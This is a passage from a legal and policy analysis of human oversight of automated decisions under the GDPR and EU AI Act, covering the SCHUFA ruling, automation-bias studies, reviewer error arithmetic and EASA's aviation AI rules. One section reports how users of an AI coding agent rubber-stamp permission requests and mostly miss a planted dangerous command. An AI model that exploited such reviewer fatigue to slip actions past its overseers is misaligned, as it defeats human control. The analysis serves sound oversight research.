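This prohibits producing a credit score only where lenders rely on it this heavily and none of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided an exception, since the national provision regulated the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide this, according to the law firm Michalsons.

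"Draws strongly" comes from the German court's question, and the CJEU did not set a threshold for it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. A lender that refuses half of its low scorers could therefore get a different answer. A commentary on Mondaq also asks what the phrase means in practice, but it says the lender made the automated decision. The judgment treats the agency's production of the score as the decision, which is why OQ could claim an explanation from SCHUFA.

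### A pending change

Article 22 may soon change. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission proposed a wider reform of digital law on 19 November 2025, separate from the regulation that amended the AI Act. The proposed Article 22 would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then use the contract exception without showing that it had no workable human alternative.

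EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change, though governments can still revise such drafts before settling on a position. The Council of the EU announced an agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the Parliament. The existing wording applies for now.

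### A reviewer who approves 99 of 100

Suppose a bank's own system proposes decisions on 100 mortgage applications, and a clerk approves 99 unchanged and alters one. Did the bank make those 99 decisions solely by automated means?

The applicants can point to SCHUFA. In that case too, a bank received the score before refusing the applicant, and the court looked at what normally happened when the score was too low. They can also argue that if a click were enough to avoid Article 22, a bank could escape its duties to explain decisions and hear objections by employing one clerk to click, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. The altered case does not help the other 99 applicants, because each of them faces a separate decision, and the question is whether a person contributed anything to it.

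The bank can reply that "solely" does not mean "mainly", and the CJEU did not broaden the word's meaning in SCHUFA. The court found that SCHUFA had produced the score automatically and treated that earlier step as the decision, without ruling on whether the lender's own refusal was solely automated. Its concern about a gap in protection also depended on there being three parties, whereas a bank that runs its own system has the information an applicant would need.

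The bank's best argument is that a clerk who almost always agrees with the system is not necessarily inattentive. If a clerk approves 99 of 100 decisions and corrects the system's only mistake, the review was perfect. If the system made ten mistakes, the same approval rate means that at least nine got through.

That rate can also be misleading about the people Article 22 is most likely to protect. If the system proposed 80 loans and 20 refusals, and the clerk reversed one refusal, the clerk changed 1% of all proposals but 5% of the refusals. The 5% figure is the fairer comparison with SCHUFA, because the finding there concerned only people whose scores were too low.

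The approval rate alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the decisions were made solely by machine, though a very high rate is a good reason to look at how the clerk works. If the clerk has two minutes for each file and sees only the score, it is hard to identify any human contribution to the 99 decisions. But a clerk who reads the full file, can change the result and agrees 99 times has taken part in all of them.

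The same clerk's record would mean something different under the AI Act's police rules. It would be irrelevant to a burglary ranking based only on profiles. For a live facial match, the issue is whether the decision has any basis besides the system's output. An officer who compares the same two photographs and agrees with the system adds a second opinion but no new evidence, and a court could reasonably find that insufficient.

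The bank's records could be decisive in a dispute over the mortgages, because the GDPR requires the company responsible for the processing to be able to show that it complies with the law's basic principles, including lawfulness. The bank could make a serious case if it had recorded what the clerk read, how long each file took and why the clerk agreed, but would struggle if it had kept only the 99 approvals.

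## Whether people catch a machine's errors

Decades before the AI Act, psychologists and engineers were studying why people like the mortgage clerk miss a machine's errors, mostly under the names automation bias, complacency and loss of skill.

### How people come to miss errors

Automation bias is an error of judgement in which a reviewer looks at the case but accepts the machine's answer despite evidence against it. A 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, traces the concept to research on aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, explains the bias by saying that people tend to do whatever takes the least thought, and accepting an answer already on the screen takes very little.

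People who miss a machine's error may act on its bad advice, which is called an error of commission. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. People may also fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, which is called an error of omission.

Complacency is a failure of attention. After months without a fault, the reviewer stops looking closely and does not see evidence that the machine is wrong. Loss of skill takes longer to develop. People who no longer do a task themselves lose the ability to tell a good answer from a bad one, so they can study a wrong output and find nothing odd about it.

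These failures can look the same from outside. If a tool misreads a CV and the recruiter rejects a good applicant, the recruiter may have trusted the score over the CV, not opened the CV, or read it without seeing that the experience fitted the job. But these failures call for different remedies. A warning might help a recruiter who trusts the score too much, and a lighter workload might help one who has stopped opening files, but a recruiter who has lost the skill of judging CVs needs practice.

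### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of how automation itself causes these failures. It is mainly about industrial plants. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

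Operators need the most skill during a failure, because the process is already behaving strangely, but automation has taken away their practice. Manual skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. Bainbridge also noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no chance to do this. The problem was partly hidden in the first automated plants because the people monitoring them were former manual operators, with skills that later generations would not have.

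Watching a machine is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer is chosen for deciding better than a person, Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task", because the person cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

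Bainbridge suggested automatic alarms, practice on simulators, and a short period of manual control in each shift. Operators at one plant would switch the process to manual on their own at night unless managers were present. Bainbridge advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. AESIA's forced-error mode mostly avoids this problem because it is used only in test environments.

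Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. The same could happen in an office. If a bank lets its system settle the easy mortgage applications and sends clerks only the doubtful ones, new clerks will have to judge hard cases without having learned on easy ones. A bank that bought the system to save on staff has little incentive to pay for the extra training.

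### When review adds more errors than it removes

Even an attentive reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose a benefits office uses a system to decide whether each of 10,000 claimants is eligible, and 2% of its decisions are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 60% of the errors, and wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions. The reviewer corrects 120 errors but introduces 294, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 374.

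The system makes 200 errors, of which the reviewer removes 120 and misses 80. The reviewer also overturns 3% of the 9,800 correct outputs, which adds 294 errors. The office ends up with 374 errors, 174 more than if the reviewer had approved everything unread.

The table varies the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns and keeps the other figures fixed.

| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left (200 without review) |
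|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 120 | 49 | 129 |
| 1% | 120 | 98 | 178 |
| 1.22% | 120 | 120 | 200 |
| 2% | 120 | 196 | 276 |
| 3% | 120 | 294 | 374 |

Review adds more errors than it removes when the reviewer overturns more than about 1.22% of correct outputs. In general, review reduces errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns.

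Even if the original reviewer caught all 200 errors, review would still do more harm than good, because it would add 294 new ones. If the reviewer kept catching errors and wrongly changing correct outputs at the original rates, review would help only once the system got more than about 4.8% of cases wrong. If the system improved until only 1% of its outputs were wrong, the reviewer would remove 60 errors and add 297. An office that upgrades its software but keeps the same review procedure may therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one.

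This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a family its benefits does more harm than wrongly paying a claimant, a reviewer who mostly catches wrongful refusals could be worth having despite adding errors overall. With the original figures, each error removed would have to be about two and a half times as harmful as each error added. The purpose of Article 14 is to reduce risks to people rather than the number of errors, so a provider could reasonably defend using such a reviewer. To do so, it would need to know how often the reviewer corrects wrong decisions and how often the reviewer overturns correct ones. A test that only plants errors measures just the first rate.

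### Doctors reading scans

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) as an example of Article 14(4)(b), the clause on automation bias, failing in practice. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked the same 200 MRI scans twice for a ruptured knee ligament, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without, in random order and with a 14-day break in between. Wang and colleagues showed the clinicians examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI completely.

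With the AI, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. They still made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these, or 45.5%, the AI was wrong and the clinician had given the right answer without it. Wang and colleagues attributed these errors to automation bias. In 833 other cases, a correct AI diagnosis put a clinician right. All 20 participants interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

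The detailed results allow the same calculation as for the benefits office. The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, and the clinicians still gave the right answer in about two-thirds of those. The 45.5% therefore does not mean that they accepted the AI's wrong answers almost half the time. When the AI was right, they went wrong less than 1% of the time. The AI's diagnoses alone would have produced about 730 errors, so the clinicians were a valuable check on it.

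Some of the 132 errors may also have come from ordinary inconsistency. In about half as many cases, clinicians changed from a wrong answer to a right one even though the AI was wrong, so they cannot have been following it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

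The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The knee clinicians also had advantages that the radiologists may have lacked, including a confidence figure beside each diagnosis. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these advantages mattered, but they show that no single detection rate applies to all human oversight.

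### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that is closer to the Act's concern with fundamental rights. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a lending game, and the professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

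Of the professionals, 460 decided alone and 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 used a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, people followed the discriminatory AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, while those using the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

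Gaudeul and colleagues do not call this automation bias, because they found that people relied too little on both AIs. The professionals chose an applicant whose overall grade was two points higher only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. It seems an overseer can distrust a machine and still pass on its discrimination, because a weak influence in the same direction over many decisions is enough to change who gets the jobs.

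The overseers in the experiment saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic AI used, whereas a real recruiter could read the CV or call a former employer. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) nevertheless concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The researchers could measure the shift because they had a comparison group without AI. An employer usually has no such group, and people may disagree about what a fair outcome would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision.

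### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

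Vaccaro and colleagues reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23, which is conventionally a small effect.

The outcome depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone by 0.54. One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People who were 81% accurate at classifying pictures of birds reached 90% with its help. People who were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews reached 69% with its help, four percentage points below the AI alone.

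Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, oversight is likely to become less reliable as AI improves. Current models are far stronger than those in the experiments, so there are presumably now more tasks on which the AI is better than the person checking it.

The comparison leaves out some of what overseers are meant to do under the Act. The experiments mostly measured accuracy and similar outcomes on a set task, but an overseer may also notice that a system is being used for the wrong purpose or that a claimant's circumstances are unusual. Where the law does not allow a machine to decide alone, the comparison between people with AI and people without it matters more, and people did better with AI.

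### Green's critique and the reply to it

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies can therefore do harm by legitimising faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing their flaws. For example, an agency criticised for an inaccurate fraud detector can answer that an official reviews every case, and keep the detector. According to the Ford School (2025), Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers have many cases to get through on a tight schedule.

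Lawmakers still rely on human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default safeguard in current American proposals for AI in government.

The usual reply is that oversight fails when organisations set it up badly, but the evidence for this is uneven. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists factors that can affect how well oversight works, including interface design, skills and training, time pressure and clear responsibilities.

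The mammogram results suggest that experience helps, but even very experienced readers got more than half the cases wrong when the AI misled them. An employer can also provide training in a few days, but not experience. The knee clinicians received instruction and did well, but because every participant received it, the experiment cannot show how much the instruction helped.

The evidence on authority is mostly indirect. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. A formal power to override would probably achieve little if staff believed their employer did not want them to use it.

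Adding an explanation of the AI's output is the most popular change to interfaces, but it has a poor record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected the combined performance of people and AI. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports a randomised study of hospital clinicians in which explanations did not meaningfully offset the effect of a biased model.

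Explanations can increase misplaced trust. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment that compared "local" explanations, about the particular case, with "global" ones, about how the system works in general. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was incorrect, they were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Physicians given local explanations tended to trust the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right.

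Withholding the AI's output when it is likely to mislead seems more promising. Wang and colleagues found that, for a range of AI outputs, clinicians did worse with the AI's help than without it. They estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis when it was more likely to mislead than to correct would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%. The estimate came from a simulation that assumed clinicians would then give the same answers they had given alone. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, also conclude that withholding poor predictions can improve the joint performance of people and AI.

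Another approach is to keep the human judgement separate from the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups combining people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes that cancelled out. A reviewer who starts from the machine's answer is more likely to repeat its mistakes. A company could therefore ask recruiters to rate an applicant before showing them the tool's score, although this would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

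Remedies can also make the problem worse. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends this idea of Bainbridge's to training, procedures and design. The local explanations fit that description, since they are meant to help people judge the AI.

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad, because clinicians in the knee study corrected about two-thirds of the AI's errors. But his argument about legitimacy still applies whenever an agency cites a human reviewer as a safeguard without having measured how well the reviewer catches errors. Article 26's requirements for competence and support partly answer that argument, but only if someone measures how well reviewers catch errors.

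### Approving an AI agent's actions

Some of the clearest evidence on workload comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks through many actions, such as editing files and running commands. A recruiter using a ranking tool may check one score per applicant, but an agent's user can get dozens of permission requests in a single task.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole piece of work.

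The gap between approval rates for commands and plans suggests that people pay more attention when a system asks them fewer and larger questions, although most commands are harmless and users may reject a plan simply because they want something different. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off the requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off.

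Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It had 1,053 paid professional testers use the agent on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

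The testers had less to lose in a test environment than developers do with their own code, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automated check, called auto mode. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the calculation for the benefits office cannot be repeated here. But the artificial setting alone does not easily explain a fall from 17% to 5% within the same experiment. The fall supports the view that the number of requests affects how well people review them.

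The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943, raising the detection rate by about half a percentage point over the automated check alone.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. The user, who may not have followed the work for hours, then has to decide about actions the check has rejected, much like the operator in Bainbridge's plant.

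## How the Act reaches aircraft

Pilots have supervised automation for decades, but Article 14 of the AI Act does not bind aircraft manufacturers. Its requirements can apply to them only through aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, and the European Commission adopts the binding ones.

### From Annex I to Article 108

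Suppose a manufacturer wants to fit an airliner with an AI system that recognises the runway in camera images and shows the pilots whether they are on course to land on it.

Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on civil aviation, is listed in Section B of Annex I. Under Article 2(2), which the European Parliament and Council reworded in 2026, only these parts of the Act apply to high-risk systems in Section B products: the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws. Three articles on regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under an authority's supervision, also apply, but only to the extent that aviation law has taken over the Act's requirements. The landing aid can therefore be high-risk even though its maker has no duty under Article 14 and the airline has none under Article 26.

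Article 108 still applies. It amends the aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components. Those requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, include human oversight. The Commission must also respect the technical and regulatory features of aviation and not interfere with the sector's existing authorities and approval procedures. Because the duty is the Commission's, a manufacturer has to act only when a requirement appears in aviation law or in the conditions for certifying its aircraft.

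The Commission does not have to consider Article 26, so whether an airline's pilots have the competence and support to oversee the landing aid depends on aviation's own rules for crews.

Under Article 60a, member states may let companies test Section B systems in real conditions to see whether they conform to Articles 8 to 15. A manufacturer could therefore test its landing aid against Article 14 before any aviation rule required it to comply.

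Some AI systems in aviation do not take this route. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists assessing training performance as a possible use of AI. If an airline used AI to grade its pilots, the system would probably be high-risk under Annex III, which covers the evaluation of workers. Articles 14 and 26 would then apply directly from December 2027, and the airline could have a firmer legal duty to oversee its grading software than the software that helps pilots land.

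### The seven added articles

Article 108 originally covered the Commission's powers over airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Digital Omnibus added nearly identical paragraphs to seven more articles of the aviation regulation: Article 27 on aircrew, Articles 31 and 32 on air operations, Articles 36 and 39 on aerodromes, and Articles 50 and 53 on air traffic controllers. Whenever the Commission uses these powers to make rules on AI safety components, it must now take the high-risk requirements into account. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the added paragraphs.

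Recital 44 calls this a "technical correction" to ensure that aviation rules cover the requirements fully. That describes the legal change fairly, since the duty already existed and the Omnibus only extended it to powers that Article 108 had left out.

But these omissions were important for human oversight. Under the original text, the Commission had to consider Article 14 when writing rules on the design of a landing aid, but not when writing rules on training the pilots who would use it.

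### What counts as a safety component

The Commission's duty covers only AI systems that are safety components. Under the 2026 definition, a system qualifies if it has a safety purpose or if its failure would be dangerous. Recital 7 adds that a system has no safety function if it is intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience. Being part of a regulated product does not by itself make a system a safety component.

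An AI system that warns pilots of other aircraft nearby clearly qualifies as a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent collisions. It would still qualify if its maker argued that the crew would probably have seen the other aircraft anyway.

The landing aid is a safety component, though less obviously so, because its failure could cause an accident. If it showed the runway slightly to the left of its real position in fog, the pilots could follow it onto the grass. Its maker could call it user assistance, since the pilots still fly the aircraft, but that label would not change its classification.

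A route planner that saves fuel has no safety function, so it is not a safety component if its errors can only make a flight longer and more expensive. But if the crew loads fuel according to its forecast, an error could leave the aircraft short of fuel over an ocean. Whether the planner is a safety component may then depend on who checks the forecast. A paper by EASA (2026) for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities takes a similar approach to aviation organisations' software tools, which may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. A dispatcher would arguably meet that standard by recalculating the fuel for each route, but not by glancing at the planner's figure.

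Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, warn that narrowing the definition any further could exclude critical systems such as AI-supported braking. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The present definition covers that brake both because it has a safety purpose and because its failure would be dangerous. The landing aid depends more heavily on the failure test, and would be harder to classify if legislators removed that test.

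### EASA's first proposal

EASA published its draft rules on trustworthy AI for consultation on 10 November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents them as a response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The draft contains detailed technical specifications and guidance on how to meet them, but does not yet attach the specifications to particular aviation regulations.

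EASA classifies AI systems mainly by how much authority they have. The table combines the levels in EASA's paper with the sublevels that Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, describes in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions | Has no direct contact with the system |
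| 1: assistance | Supports a person's work (1A) or decisions (1B) | Decides and acts |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Decides or acts automatically, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with a person | Oversees the system |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Can override it (3A) or cannot (3B) |

In cooperation, the AI helps a person reach their own goal under a fixed division of tasks. In collaboration, the two work towards a shared goal and can redivide the tasks as the situation changes. Collaboration is harder to oversee, because the pilot has to keep track of who is doing what.

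FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit tool that helps crews compare options and see where information is uncertain, could be a Level 1 system. Its developer, Kairós, says the pilot remains the decision-maker (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers only Level 1 and 2 systems that use supervised or unsupervised machine learning. EASA plans to add generative AI and other techniques later. A cockpit assistant built on a large language model would therefore fall outside the first proposal even if it only gave advice.

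### What EASA expects of the human role

EASA considers that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants the person to have a clear and workable role, which includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It also suggests that authorities ask whether that role is realistic both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

At Level 1, this mostly concerns how pilots use advice. The crew using the landing aid would need to know when low sun or snow makes it unreliable, and how to land without it. At Level 2, the system might adjust the approach by itself. The pilots would then also need to see what it was doing, get a warning early enough to act, and be able to take over. Recovery is a useful addition to the abilities listed in Article 14, because a pilot who overrides the system still has to return the aircraft to stable control. At Level 3, there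 may be no pilot to do any of this, and EASA asks who remains responsible for the decision.

EASA also looks beyond automation bias, the only bias that Article 14 names, and notes that operators may trust a system too little as well as too much. Waller's slides include loss of skill in EASA's ethics assessment and move over-reliance to human factors. A manufacturer that had to address under-trust, over-reliance and loss of skill would be dealing with much of what Bainbridge described in 1983.

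The proposal also limits the systems themselves. Halldale quotes EASA as saying the agency would at first cap how critical an AI system's function may be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning while in service. Developers would have to retrain them offline and introduce updates through a controlled process. This should help overseers, because the landing aid will not suddenly change after a pilot has learned where it tends to go wrong.

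The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Taken literally, this would rule out much of Level 2, where the system takes some decisions automatically. The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can trace how they reach their outputs. EASA would allow a system to take decisions under human oversight if the person's role is workable.

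### When the human is remote or absent

EASA is already considering steps beyond its first proposal. On 3 June 2026 it published a draft third issue of its Concept Paper, a guidance document on how it might assess AI systems. The second issue covered Levels 1 and 2, and the draft adds Level 3. EASA (2026) writes that Level 3 applications could lead to operations in which the human user is "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". EASA accepted comments on the draft until 12 August.

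Someone watching a cargo aircraft from the ground could still override it if the data link worked and the warning came in time. If nobody is watching during the operation, people can only set limits beforehand and study the records afterwards. Baum and Laux would still count that as a form of control over the process, but Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system while it is in use.

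A Level 3B system, which nobody can override, would be very hard to reconcile with Article 14 if that article applied directly, even allowing for its qualifiers. But Article 14 does not bind the manufacturer, so the Commission could conclude that good enough engineering makes human intervention unnecessary.

Mitchell told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, and expects the first Level 3B approvals in 2050. Given how fast AI has advanced, those estimates may be too late. The draft Concept Paper suggests that EASA wants to work out how to assess the technology before it arrives.

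### The missing second proposal

EASA's first proposal sets out general specifications, and a second is needed to connect them to the existing rules for pilots, airlines, aerodromes and other parts of aviation. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) and Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026.

It had not appeared in EASA's list of public consultations by 2 December 2026. EASA may have consulted selected parties, since it lists such focused consultations separately, according to its *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*. Work on the first proposal was also unfinished in September, when Ryan reported that the consultation had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments.

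EASA can still impose requirements in the meantime. It said in its May 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for products with novel features that the ordinary specifications do not cover. The maker of the landing aid might therefore have to satisfy EASA about the pilots' role before any general AI rule existed. But special conditions apply to one project at a time, and other manufacturers cannot be sure they will face the same ones.

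### Is "taken into account" enough?

There are good reasons to let the aviation regulator decide what oversight means in an aircraft. Article 14 requires a safe state after a stop, which is harder to define for an aircraft because it cannot halt in mid-air. If the landing aid fails 60 metres above the ground, the safest response might be to climb away, but if it fails earlier, the pilots might have time to switch to another aid. EASA also assesses the rest of the aircraft, so it can judge how the landing aid works with the autopilot, the alarms and the crew. Finally, aircraft need approval before they enter service, whereas most providers of Annex III systems can assess their own compliance.

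The wording is nevertheless weak. The Commission has to consider Article 14, but it does not have to reproduce it or match its level of protection. The duty arises only when the Commission adopts rules on AI safety components, and the Commission has no deadline for adopting any. If the Commission gave reasons for departing from Article 14, it would be hard to show that it had failed to take the article into account.

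The Omnibus treats machinery more strictly, although it moved machinery into Section B too. The Commission must add health and safety requirements to the machinery regulation that "shall ensure" that the relevant high-risk requirements "are reflected". These rules must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani still object that workers have no guaranteed safeguards until then. They point out that manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. For aviation, the Commission has no such deadline and no duty to provide a level of protection consistent with the Act. A court comparing the two provisions could reasonably infer that legislators meant to give the Commission more freedom over aircraft.

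In Recital 27, however, the European Parliament and Council say they expect the laws in Section B to incorporate "in due course" requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. A court could use the recital to interpret the aviation provisions, but a recital cannot by itself impose a duty that the articles leave out.

Industry influence is another concern. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the group that helped develop the first proposal included Amazon, Boeing, Thales, the training company CAE and the US Federal Aviation Administration. EASA needs their technical knowledge, but manufacturers have an interest in rules their products can easily meet. If the Commission had to match Article 14's level of protection, critics could judge the final rules by that standard.

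For assistance and teaming, the weak wording has caused little visible harm so far, because EASA's approach to the human role is in some respects more demanding than Article 14. The wording leaves much more room for harm at Level 3, where manufacturers may one day ask EASA to certify aircraft that nobody can override.

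## When the pilot can overrule the machine, and when not

Aviation law already gives the pilot-in-command the last word on today's flights in most cases, whatever EASA decides about AI. Under the EU's common rules of the air, Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012, the pilot-in-command has final authority over the aircraft and is responsible for it even while someone else is at the controls. The pilot-in-command may also depart from the rules of the air if safety makes that absolutely necessary, and can therefore refuse an instruction to fly into a thunderstorm. This authority is of little use unless someone is in a position to exercise it, so other rules determine who must be present.

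### Two pilots in the cockpit

EU law requires two pilots for commercial flights in large aeroplanes. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives the number of lives at stake as a main reason, since an airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many people as the small aircraft that one pilot may fly. Even if the EU repealed the rule, a manufacturer seeking to certify a large aircraft for one pilot would still have to show that one person can cope with the workload, including navigation, radio calls and command decisions.

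The two pilots do not both have to be active all the time. One may leave the cockpit briefly, for example to use the toilet, if a qualified pilot stays at the controls. Pilots may also take turns to nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly.

EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) makes a non-binding recommendation that a second authorised person always be in the cockpit. EASA first gave this advice in 2015, left the matter to each airline's risk assessment in 2016, and returned to its original advice in May 2026. It cites four events in which a pilot was alone, including the Germanwings crash of 2015 and a Lufthansa flight in 2024. On the Lufthansa flight, the lone pilot became incapacitated and the aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes (Dubois, *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says*). The second person can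 be a flight attendant, who would open the door and raise the alarm but could not fly the aircraft.

### Drones that somebody can stop

The EU's drone rules, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947, divide flights into three categories by risk. The lowest-risk category, "open", covers most hobby flying. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg and must normally stay within sight and no more than 120 metres above the ground. The remote pilot must be able to keep control of it during the flight, with exceptions such as a lost radio link. This rules out autonomous operation, which the regulation defines as a flight in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. A farmer's drone may still follow a programmed route over a field, because the farmer can interrupt it.

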